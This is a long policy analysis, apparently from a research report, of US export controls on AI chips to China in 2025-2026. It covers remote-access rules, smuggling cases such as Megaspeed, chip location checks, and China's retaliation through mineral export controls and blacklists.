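In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS, which had previously refused such licences by default, now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The memory limit closes the gap that the H20 exposed. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800, while Nvidia's newer B200 is well over them at about 36,000 and 8,000.

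One of the many conditions on exporters is that China's total purchases of a chip, measured in TPP, may not exceed 50% of what American customers have received of the same chip since it went on sale. If American customers have received a million H200s, China can buy up to 500,000. For China to buy three million, the number the Council on Foreign Relations considered, American customers would need to have received six million, which is more than the total number of chips of all types that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. But the cap applies to each product separately, so a different chip below the performance limits would have its own allowance.

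The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Read literally, this would rule out most sales during a shortage, because customers have booked all of TSMC's capacity of the kind the H200 needs. The condition's effect on sales therefore depends on how strictly officials interpret it.

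The chips also may not go to military or military-intelligence users, and the buyer must keep such users from reaching them over a network. The exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, and must do so in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan pass through the country on their way to China. If the buyer rents the chips out, nobody may share the parameters of models trained on them with users not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Publishing a model for anyone to download, as many Chinese companies do, seems to breach that condition, but BIS would have a hard time proving which chips were used to train it.

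Oddly, the rule lets a Chinese company apply to install H200s in Shanghai, but BIS still refuses by default if the same company wants them for its own data centre in Malaysia.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years Chinese companies could use restricted chips without owning them. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them remotely to a company in Beijing.

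This became a large business. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times analysis which found that companies with Chinese part-owners or customers had built at least 29 of the 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into such companies. In August 2026 US officials were mapping these arrangements after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). By early November Chinese AI firms expected new restrictions and were hurrying to rent more capacity abroad, three people told Reuters (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, AsiaOne, 2026).

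The restrictions came within days, and the rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

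Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest account of the rule's terms. The rule controls the movement of chips, and BIS still does not treat renting as an export in itself. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. In export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is very likely. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, and it covers chips built into foreign-made machines.

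Computing power is significant above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

or 95 servers of eight chips each. With B200s, the limit comes at about 330 chips. An H200 counts the same as an H100 because TPP leaves out memory, so 760 H200s could run a model considerably faster and still stay within the limit.

| Illustrative task | H100s needed | Compared with the threshold |
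|---|---|---|
| Run Maven at its peak in the Iran war, low estimate | 46 | 6% |
| Read all messages of 100 million people | 350 | 46% |
| Read all messages of 1.4 billion people | 4,900 | 6.5 times |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model in 18 days | 10,000 | 13 times |

A customer just below the threshold could therefore read every message that about 217 million people send. This matters little for China's own surveillance, because Chinese police have chips at home and are unlikely to send citizens' messages to Malaysia. The limit mainly affects training. Training the model in the table on 760 H100s would take about eight months. Training xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would take more than 50 years. Chinese companies can thus rent enough computing power for ordinary business but too little to train a leading model.

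A customer could get round a limit on single buildings by renting 700 chips in each of ten buildings. The rule therefore counts together the chips in "linked data centres", which are sites that share resources, balance work among themselves and copy data as a single system. This restricts training more effectively than running models, because chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly, which links their data centres almost by definition. A company answering users' questions can run separate copies of its model at unconnected sites. Morrison Foerster expects the counting method to be one of the main subjects of the public comments, which close on 19 January 2027.

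The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. This exemption favours operators whom Washington can question about their customers.

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS is relying on data centres' need for new chips to make them comply, since it has no easy way to take back the old ones. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of these earlier deals contestable.

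The controls leave a large gap. *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), points out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, because chips that never leave the country are not exports.

### Resale and shell buyers

The simplest way to smuggle chips into China is for a company in a country that can import them to buy them and resell them to China. Smugglers may also order through a shell company with a clean record and an address outside China to hide the real customer. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell to distributors and data-centre operators, so a false statement by one buyer can mislead every seller earlier in the chain.

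Inspectors can visit a data centre and count its servers, but even this check can fail. In a case now before a New York court, prosecutors allege that the defendants shipped the real servers to China and then showed American inspectors fake ones, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

### Megaspeed

That case involves Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, according to a government statement in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In June 2025 American agents and Singaporean officers inspected its premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who left in August. Nvidia also put the company on its "no sell" list in June. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed might have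 helped China obtain $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia replied that it had checked and found no sign of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware. Senator Cotton's office wrote to the Commerce Department asking for an investigation, apparently unaware that one was already under way.

In its own inquiry, Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for eight months and asked Washington for help but received little, according to sources in CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months* (2026). The police did not find enough evidence that she had committed an offence, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role. Singapore has barred her from returning, and the police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

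The affair became a scandal in November 2026, when news organisations reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with her. Some American officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies it, and Reuters has been unable to verify the allegation. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. On 23 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba disputes the decision and says it has never diverted chips in breach of American rules.

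AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes records that Reuters then obtained of 110 internal contract approvals at Megaspeed from 2024 and 2025. The records list US$13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware (the headline is in Singapore dollars). One is a US$1.52 billion order linked to Apex for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At about US$3.5 million each, these were probably cabinets of 72 chips. If so, the order came to roughly 80,000 H100 equivalents, about a hundred times the new threshold. The records concern computing power for rent and do not show any hardware reaching China.

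The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges on 8 December 2026 against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, for diverting servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors allege that Shao conspired with a former sales manager at the American server maker Super Micro and one of its co-founders, Yih-Shyan Liaw, to send more than $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to the Reuters story *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (The Straits Times, 2026). The Justice Department says one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radars. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Shao and the former sales manager are fugitives, and a former Super Micro contractor pleaded guilty in October. Prosecutors have not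 charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful, or Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals".

### Jensen Huang's testimony

Five days before the indictment, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Nvidia had long maintained that nobody was diverting its best chips to China. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), the hearing was the first time Huang had acknowledged the smuggling in public. He also said that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centres, but he told Congress that week that he had seen no evidence of Megaspeed diverting chips to China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules and argued that it cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate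 scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Senators of both parties were unpersuaded. In his opening statement, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, grouped smuggling with remote access and wanted "that door" locked (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The two are different problems, because smuggling is illegal but renting chips in Malaysia was mostly legal until November, so police could not have stopped most of it.

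Nvidia's point about the supply chain is reasonable, since a chipmaker cannot follow every server. But Nvidia profits from each sale, whoever ends up with the chip, so it has little reason to check closely where its chips go. Because the testimony went against the company's interest, it is more convincing as evidence that smuggling happens than as evidence of how well Nvidia guards against it.

### The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts

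Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so the total could be closer to two million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own about one million H100 equivalents, not counting smuggled chips. If SemiAnalysis is right, smuggling has at least doubled China's stock.

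It compares the number of chips that leave the factories with the smaller number that data centres outside China are known to hold. Public trade statistics offer a check. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it goes first. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. The average server reaching China through Malaysia or Indonesia costs $350,000 to $450,000, about the price of a machine with eight advanced AI chips. The analysts put this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

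The trade figures support at most about a quarter of the headline estimate. At $400,000 each, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers. An eight-chip Blackwell server draws about 14 kilowatts, so even if every server held restricted chips, together they would need only about 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate has to come from earlier years, other routes such as re-exports from the United States, and unpublished data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

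The customs category also includes ordinary servers, as Nanos and colleagues acknowledge, and a server's price does not identify the chips inside it. Ordinary servers became more expensive just as the average price jumped, because the price of memory rose sharply in 2026, but their prices rose by tens of thousands of dollars, not hundreds of thousands. Chips missing from the count outside China might also be in warehouses or unreported data centres. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. If the total is 1.5 gigawatts, either the trade grew very fast afterwards or that estimate was too low. There is good evidence that billions of dollars' worth of chips have been smuggled, but not yet for the figure of 1.5 gigawatts.

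Penalties are small compared with such sums. In the 12 months to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for smuggling semiconductor technology to China, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 4% of the $11 billion, and it includes penalties for technology other than AI chips. Prison sentences may deter people more than fines do, but two of the three defendants in the New York case are beyond the reach of US authorities.

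### Chips that report their location

Inspectors would need to visit fewer data centres if they could check chips' locations remotely. The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 400 kilometres each way, so the chip is in or near Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer. The chip's owner could make it seem farther away by delaying the answer, but could not make it seem nearer because the answer cannot be sped up.

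The method fails if someone extracts the key from the chip and uses it to answer from a computer in Singapore. Someone can also keep a chip offline, although inspectors would at least know which chips to look for. And a location check doesn't stop a company in Beijing from renting a chip in Malaysia and using it over a network, because the chip is where it is reported to be.

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on advanced chips for export. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea. Reuters reported in December that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Some researchers have proposed going further, with chips that stop working unless the manufacturer regularly renews a digital licence. The US government could then disable chips that Chinese companies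 already had, which it cannot do with a ban on sales.

Beijing responded to these ideas before any of them became law. On 31 July 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them, because hackers would find them too. Within weeks, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

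Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and the Chinese government had another motive, since it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. But the suspicion had some basis. Documents Edward Snowden leaked showed US National Security Agency staff opening parcels of Cisco network equipment to install spying devices before they reached foreign customers. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Chinese buyers could also see the laboratory tests required by the January 2026 rule as a chance to tamper with their chips.

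The distrust also has a technical basis. A location check works only if the chip's owner can't alter the software that performs it, because otherwise the owner would switch it off. But an owner who can't alter the software usually can't be certain what else it does. The security dilemma therefore applies to location checks as well as to the chips, since the buyer may be unable to tell a chip that only reports its position from one that could also shut down on command. Even a modest check gives a cautious government a reason to keep the hardware out of its ministries and power stations.

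Buyers in other countries may feel differently. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, might get its next licence sooner if it can prove where its chips are. Such a company may worry more about sudden rule changes than about hidden software. Nanos and colleagues write that after the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for data centres there.

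### Whether the controls slow China's military and police

The controls can't keep AI out of drones, targeting software or facial recognition, which need few chips. Even blacklisted Chinese universities have obtained Nvidia chips, according to procurement records described in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026). The best argument for the controls is that they could still slow the next generation of military and surveillance AI. Chinese military bodies want to use models from companies such as DeepSeek, so a delay to DeepSeek's next model would delay them too. A chip shortage could also keep the police from using language models to watch millions of cameras all day, because that would strain China's present supply.

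There is good evidence that the chip shortage affects Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not money. Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing power in Southeast Asia, which would make little sense if Alibaba could buy enough good chips for its data centres in China.

It is less clear whether this has weakened Chinese AI. The best Chinese models are still only months behind the American ones. DeepSeek's V3 doesn't show whether the controls work, because the company trained it on H800s, which were legal when Nvidia sold them and nearly as good as H100s. Later Chinese developers could rent chips abroad. The controls have therefore never been properly tested, though the November rule may change that. If the rule holds and Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the leaks probably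 explain why the gap has been small. If the rule holds and the gap stays the same, better methods and copying matter more than chips.

No public evidence shows that the controls have delayed a Chinese weapon or surveillance system. If they had, evidence of the delay would be hard to find, because armies do not announce postponed projects. The Chinese army would also be among the last to run short of chips, since Beijing can put the army's orders first.

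### Whether they speed up Chinese self-reliance

Critics of the embargo argue that it gives Chinese chipmakers the customers they lacked. Before 2022 few Chinese companies wanted Huawei's AI chips, because Nvidia's were better and programmers already knew Nvidia's software. A company that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to adapt its programs to Huawei's. Huawei then earns money for research, learns from its customers' complaints and gets better software, so its next chip is easier to sell. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang has an interest in the argument because he wants to sell there, but Chinese chipmakers' sales also support it. The revenue of Cambricon, Huawei's smaller rival, was more than 40 times higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier.

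China wanted to make its own chips long before the embargo. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. The embargo led private companies to adopt the same goal. Chinese officials have since restricted demand for Nvidia's chips. In January 2026, when Washington was ready to license the H200, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told import agents the chip was not permitted.

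Huawei also no longer lacks customers. It already sells every chip it can make, and American and allied controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit its output. Selling Nvidia's H200s to China would therefore do little to slow Huawei in 2026, because buyers would take both companies' chips. The argument that controls push China toward self-reliance is stronger against a policy that bans chips but lets China buy the machines to make them. It will also become stronger if Chinese firms learn to make good memory and extreme-ultraviolet machines, since they would then have a captive market for what they produce.

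The two arguments are compatible, because the controls can limit China's computing power now and strengthen its chip industry later. Which effect matters more depends partly on how soon AI could give one side a lasting advantage. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay far behind Nvidia until at least 2030. If that is right, someone who thinks the next four years will decide the contest has good reason to accept a stronger Huawei in the 2030s. Someone who expects the rivalry to last for decades has more reason to worry about losing the chokepoint, because the United States can't cut China off from chips that China makes for itself.

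## How China retaliates through minerals and blacklists

China can withhold minerals that American companies need for radars, magnets and chipmaking machines, though it can't cut the United States off from AI chips because it makes too few for itself. Since 2023 it has restricted mineral exports in response to many new American chip controls and blacklists, often within days. This has won it concessions, including renewed access to some Nvidia chips, but it has also given Washington a reason to pay for mines and refineries outside China, which would weaken the threat.

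### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to the US Geological Survey's annual *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026). Gallium is not scarce, since bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains a little of it, and refineries can extract it from liquid they already process. But Chinese refineries sell it so cheaply that few others extract it, and Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped production between 2013 and 2016.

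Engineers use gallium compounds for chips that handle radio waves or high voltages, such as those in phones, newer military radars and, increasingly, data-centre power supplies. Integrated circuits account for 74% of American gallium consumption, according to USGS's *Gallium Statistics and Information*, but AI processors are mostly silicon and need hardly any gallium. China also refines about 60% of the world's germanium, a by-product of zinc refining and coal burning. Germanium goes into the optical fibres that connect servers and into the lenses of thermal sights.

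Rare earths matter mainly for magnets. The strongest permanent magnets contain neodymium, and small additions of dysprosium or terbium keep them magnetic when hot. These magnets move the fins of guided missiles and the stage that positions a wafer inside a lithography machine. The Pentagon says an F-35 fighter contains about 420 kilograms of rare earths. Yttrium, another rare earth, protects the inside of the chambers where chipmakers etch wafers. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (Kok, 2026) puts China's share of rare earth production at more than 70%, somewhat below its share of refining.

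A cutoff would hurt some users much sooner than others. A chip factory keeps the magnets in the machines it already owns, but has to replace yttrium-coated parts as they wear out. According to *Japan is Just “Months” Away From Running Out* (Bleeker, 2026), Japan had only months of yttrium left in October 2026. But Bleeker was writing for investors in American rare-earth companies, who gain from talk of shortages.

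The sums of money involved are tiny. American industry uses roughly 19 tonnes of gallium a year. At the Chinese price of late 2024, that cost

19,000 kg × $420 ≈ $8 million

China gives up almost no revenue when it refuses to sell gallium and germanium. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese export ban on both would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01% of its output. Although that loss is small for the country, a ban would seriously hurt a radar maker with no other supplier.

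Replacing Chinese gallium should take a few years. In October 2025 the United States and Australia agreed to back a plant in Western Australia that would make about 100 tonnes a year, five times what American industry uses. Replacing Chinese rare earths will take longer. The elements are so chemically similar that a refinery has to repeat the separation step hundreds of times. China has most of the experience with this process, and it banned exports of the technology in December 2023. New mines take even longer, and the International Energy Agency found in 2021 that they took 16 years on average from discovery to production.

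### Measures and their triggers

| American or allied step | China's reply | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: the Netherlands requires licences for more ASML machines | 3 July: licences for gallium and germanium | 3 |
| 17 October 2023: the US tightens its chip controls | 20 October: licences for graphite, used in batteries | 3 |
| 2 December 2024: the US restricts high-bandwidth memory and blacklists 140 organisations | 3 December: ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | 1 |
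| 2 April 2025: President Trump announces "reciprocal" tariffs | 4 April: licences for seven rare earths; 27 US organisations blacklisted | 2 |
| 30 September 2025: the US extends its blacklist to subsidiaries | 9 October: controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods that contain Chinese ones | 9 |
| 8 June 2026: the Pentagon enlarges its list of Chinese military companies | 22 June: export ban for ten US firms; 46 barred from government procurement | 14 |
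| 23–31 July 2026: new US lists and import bans | 5 August: stricter controls on drone parts, and other measures | 5 |
| 15 November 2026: the US restricts remote access to chips | 17 November: a threat of countermeasures | 2 |

China did not always acknowledge that it was retaliating. In 2023, it said its gallium controls were not aimed at any country. But export controls take time to draft, so officials probably had some of these measures ready and waited for an occasion to use them.

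The early controls raised prices more than they stopped production. The price of gallium in China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2025), partly because exporters had to name a final user for every shipment and foreign traders could not rebuild their stocks. Buyers also got around the 2024 ban, much as Chinese companies got around chip controls. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported more antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico in five months than in nearly three years before that.

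### Magnets for chips

The rare-earth licensing rules that China introduced in April 2025 did much more damage, because they applied to every country and Chinese officials approved licences slowly. Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week in May because it lacked magnets. Washington retaliated by telling Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop selling chip design software to China. After talks in London in June, China sped up its approvals, and in early July the United States let software sales resume.

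Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again that summer was also part of the magnet deal. This is the clearest case of China's minerals changing American chip policy, although Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sales.

The next round began with the Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025. Until then, a blacklisted Chinese company could buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that the rule automatically covered any firm in which blacklisted owners together held at least 50%, so two blacklisted companies with 25% each would be enough.

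China replied in October with export controls that *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025) called its most stringent yet. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export its own product if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the product's value. For a $200 million lithography machine, the threshold would be $200,000 worth of rare earths. Officials would also decide case by case whether to license rare earths for making advanced chips or for developing AI with possible military uses. China was claiming a say over AI chips that other countries make, on the same principle that the United States had used since 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

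Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and controls on software. But on 30 October he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and the two governments then suspended both sets of rules for a year.

### Nexperia

By then the dispute had stopped factories in countries outside it. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes diodes and transistors, simple chips that cost a few cents each. It makes most of its wafers in Europe, but a factory in Dongguan, in southern China, packages about 70% of its output. The United States had blacklisted Wingtech in December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia.

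On the day the rule appeared, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's main decisions under a 1952 law meant for emergencies. It said the Chinese chief executive was mismanaging the company and might move its technology to China. An Amsterdam court suspended him within days. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to win an exemption, but the Dutch minister denied acting under American pressure. On 4 October China banned exports from the Dongguan factory.

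Carmakers had only a few weeks' stock of the chips. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico in late October and cut output in the United States and Canada. If a car needs 500 of these chips at five cents each, $25 worth of missing parts can hold up a $30,000 car. Other firms make similar chips, but carmakers have to test a new part for months before they can use it.

China began granting exemptions after the Busan meeting, and the Dutch suspended their order on 19 November. But Nexperia's European and Chinese halves kept fighting, and the European half refused to send wafers to Dongguan. No government involved seems to have wanted to stop a car factory in Mexico. Officials who impose such measures often can't see which companies depend on the goods, so they may do far more harm than they intend.

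### What became of the suspended measures

The American and Chinese suspensions were due to end in November 2026, and both governments extended them by only two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the return of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027. China extended the suspension of its October 2025 rare-earth controls to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended relief for the American organisations it had blacklisted in April 2025. Chinese exporters still have to apply for a licence to supply the 16 organisations on its export control list, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). On 24 November, China suspended its ban on exporting gallium,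 germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January.

The truce left some of China's export controls in place. China still requires licences for the seven rare earths it listed in April 2025, including dysprosium and terbium. The suspension covers five others, such as holmium and erbium, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China also still bans exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to the American armed forces, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). So American arms makers have had no relief from that ban during the truce.

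The suspended rules take effect again by default, so either government can restart the dispute by letting the deadline pass. The wider trade truce also ends on 10 January, and in late November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

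### The exchange of June 2026

On 8 June the Pentagon added 80 Chinese parent companies and 188 affiliates to its list of "Chinese military companies", according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*. They included the technology companies Alibaba and Baidu and the carmaker BYD. A listing bars the Pentagon from buying from a company directly from 30 June 2026, and through other suppliers a year later, but the company can still trade with other American customers. The listing is also a sign to investors and customers that harsher measures may follow.

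The legal criteria for the list cover companies that contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. The United States argues that the Pentagon should not finance firms that help a rival's army. *China accuses US of power abuse with expanded blacklist of Chinese firms* (Cai, 2026) reports Beijing's objection that Washington was using national security as a cover for holding back Chinese companies abroad. Shanghai Metals Market adds that the Pentagon treated participation in ordinary industrial programmes as evidence of military links. Both sides have a point, because a company like Alibaba can sell cloud computing to both shops and an army.

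China replied on 22 June. The Commerce Ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations and told people in other countries not to pass Chinese-origin dual-use goods on to them. The list included Oshkosh Defense, Ball Aerospace, the radar maker IMSAR, the drone makers Red Cat and Teal, and L3Harris Maritime Services. It also included two rare-earth companies: MP Materials, which runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States, at Mountain Pass in California, and USA Rare Earth, which is building a magnet factory in Oklahoma. The Finance Ministry barred 46 American firms from Chinese government procurement the same day.

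The procurement ban was mostly symbolic because it covered subsidiaries of Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, which American law already bars from selling weapons to China. Kok quotes several researchers who called China's whole response calibrated, and one noted that it spared Nvidia and other big chipmakers. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026), however, described the export ban as one of the most significant escalations since Busan. Both assessments can be right, since China did little immediate damage but targeted companies that the US is counting on to end its dependence on Chinese minerals.

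It is unclear how much the ban hurts those two companies. Shanghai Metals Market argues that MP Materials relies on Chinese refineries, chemicals and technical help, and will face higher costs. But MP Materials stopped shipping its ore concentrate to China in April 2025, so the point about refineries is out of date. Shanghai Metals Market also says USA Rare Earth's magnet factory will open in 2028, while Kok reports that the factory should open in 2026 and the company's Texas mine in 2028. If Kok is right, there is less time for a lack of Chinese help to delay the factory. Drone makers may be more exposed. When China sanctioned the American company Skydio in October 2024, Skydio had to limit customers to one battery per drone.

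### July to December 2026

China retaliated against Europe in the same way in July. After the European Union sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia's war, China banned dual-use exports to the same number of European organisations, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026).

Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) describes several more steps Washington took that month. The Pentagon published a list of 130 research institutions in China, Russia and Iran that it suspects of acquiring technology improperly. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates communications equipment, barred imports of new models of advanced robots and power inverters. The Department of Homeland Security then added 43 Chinese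 companies to a forced-labour list.

China's reply on 5 August closely matched several of these steps. It blacklisted six organisations it accused of helping with sanctions over Xinjiang, and an American laboratory it accused of assisting the communications regulator. It stopped American firms from doing follow-up factory inspections for Chinese product certificates. It also opened a security investigation into imported printers and copiers with foreign software, the first such investigation of foreign trade. The most militarily important measure was a strict case-by-case review of exports of drones and their parts to the United States. The Commerce Ministry called its measures "overall restrained", according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026), and warned of more if Washington continued.

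Washington continued its restrictions with the November rule on renting chips abroad. On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry said China "will take countermeasures" if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

By early December Beijing had announced no countermeasure to that rule. A week after the threat it extended the suspension of its gallium ban. On 1 December the ministry protested an American warning to businesses about new Chinese laws but again announced no countermeasure, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026). China may have decided that a trade deal matters more than retaliating. It may also be waiting. The truce runs out on 10 January, and the data centres that serve Chinese customers have until 17 February to get licences,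 so Beijing can still act before it feels the rule's full effect.

### The reasons each side gives

Both governments cite national security to justify their controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the November rule as a way to keep sensitive technology from threatening American national security. China's ministry cited national security and "international obligations such as non-proliferation" when it blacklisted the ten American organisations in June, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). A separate statement the same day called the ban a response to the Pentagon's list.

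China's security argument has some basis, because dysprosium goes into missiles that could one day hit Chinese ships. China defended earlier limits on rare-earth exports at the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a way to conserve resources, but lost in 2014. It now relies on a 2020 export control law and on national security, which trade judges are reluctant to examine. When China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO should not judge national security matters.

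The bargains of 2025 make both governments' security reasons for their export controls less convincing. If China believed that gallium sales to American companies endangered it, it would be unlikely to resume them in return for a trade deal. The same reasoning applies to the United States, which suspended the Affiliates Rule and allowed sales of the H20 chip. China's ban on sales to the American military fits its stated reasons better, since Beijing has kept it throughout the truce.

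### Mines, price floors and Pax Silica

A threat to cut off supplies becomes less effective once a state carries it out, because buyers then take the risk seriously. Suppose American officials had put the chance of a complete gallium and germanium ban at 1% a year in 2022. If a ban would cause a loss of $3.4 billion, the expected cost was $34 million a year. Raising the chance to 20% after the 2024 ban would raise the expected cost to $680 million a year, enough to justify several new plants. These probabilities are invented, but the reasoning explains why governments ignored the problem for decades and then spent heavily on it.

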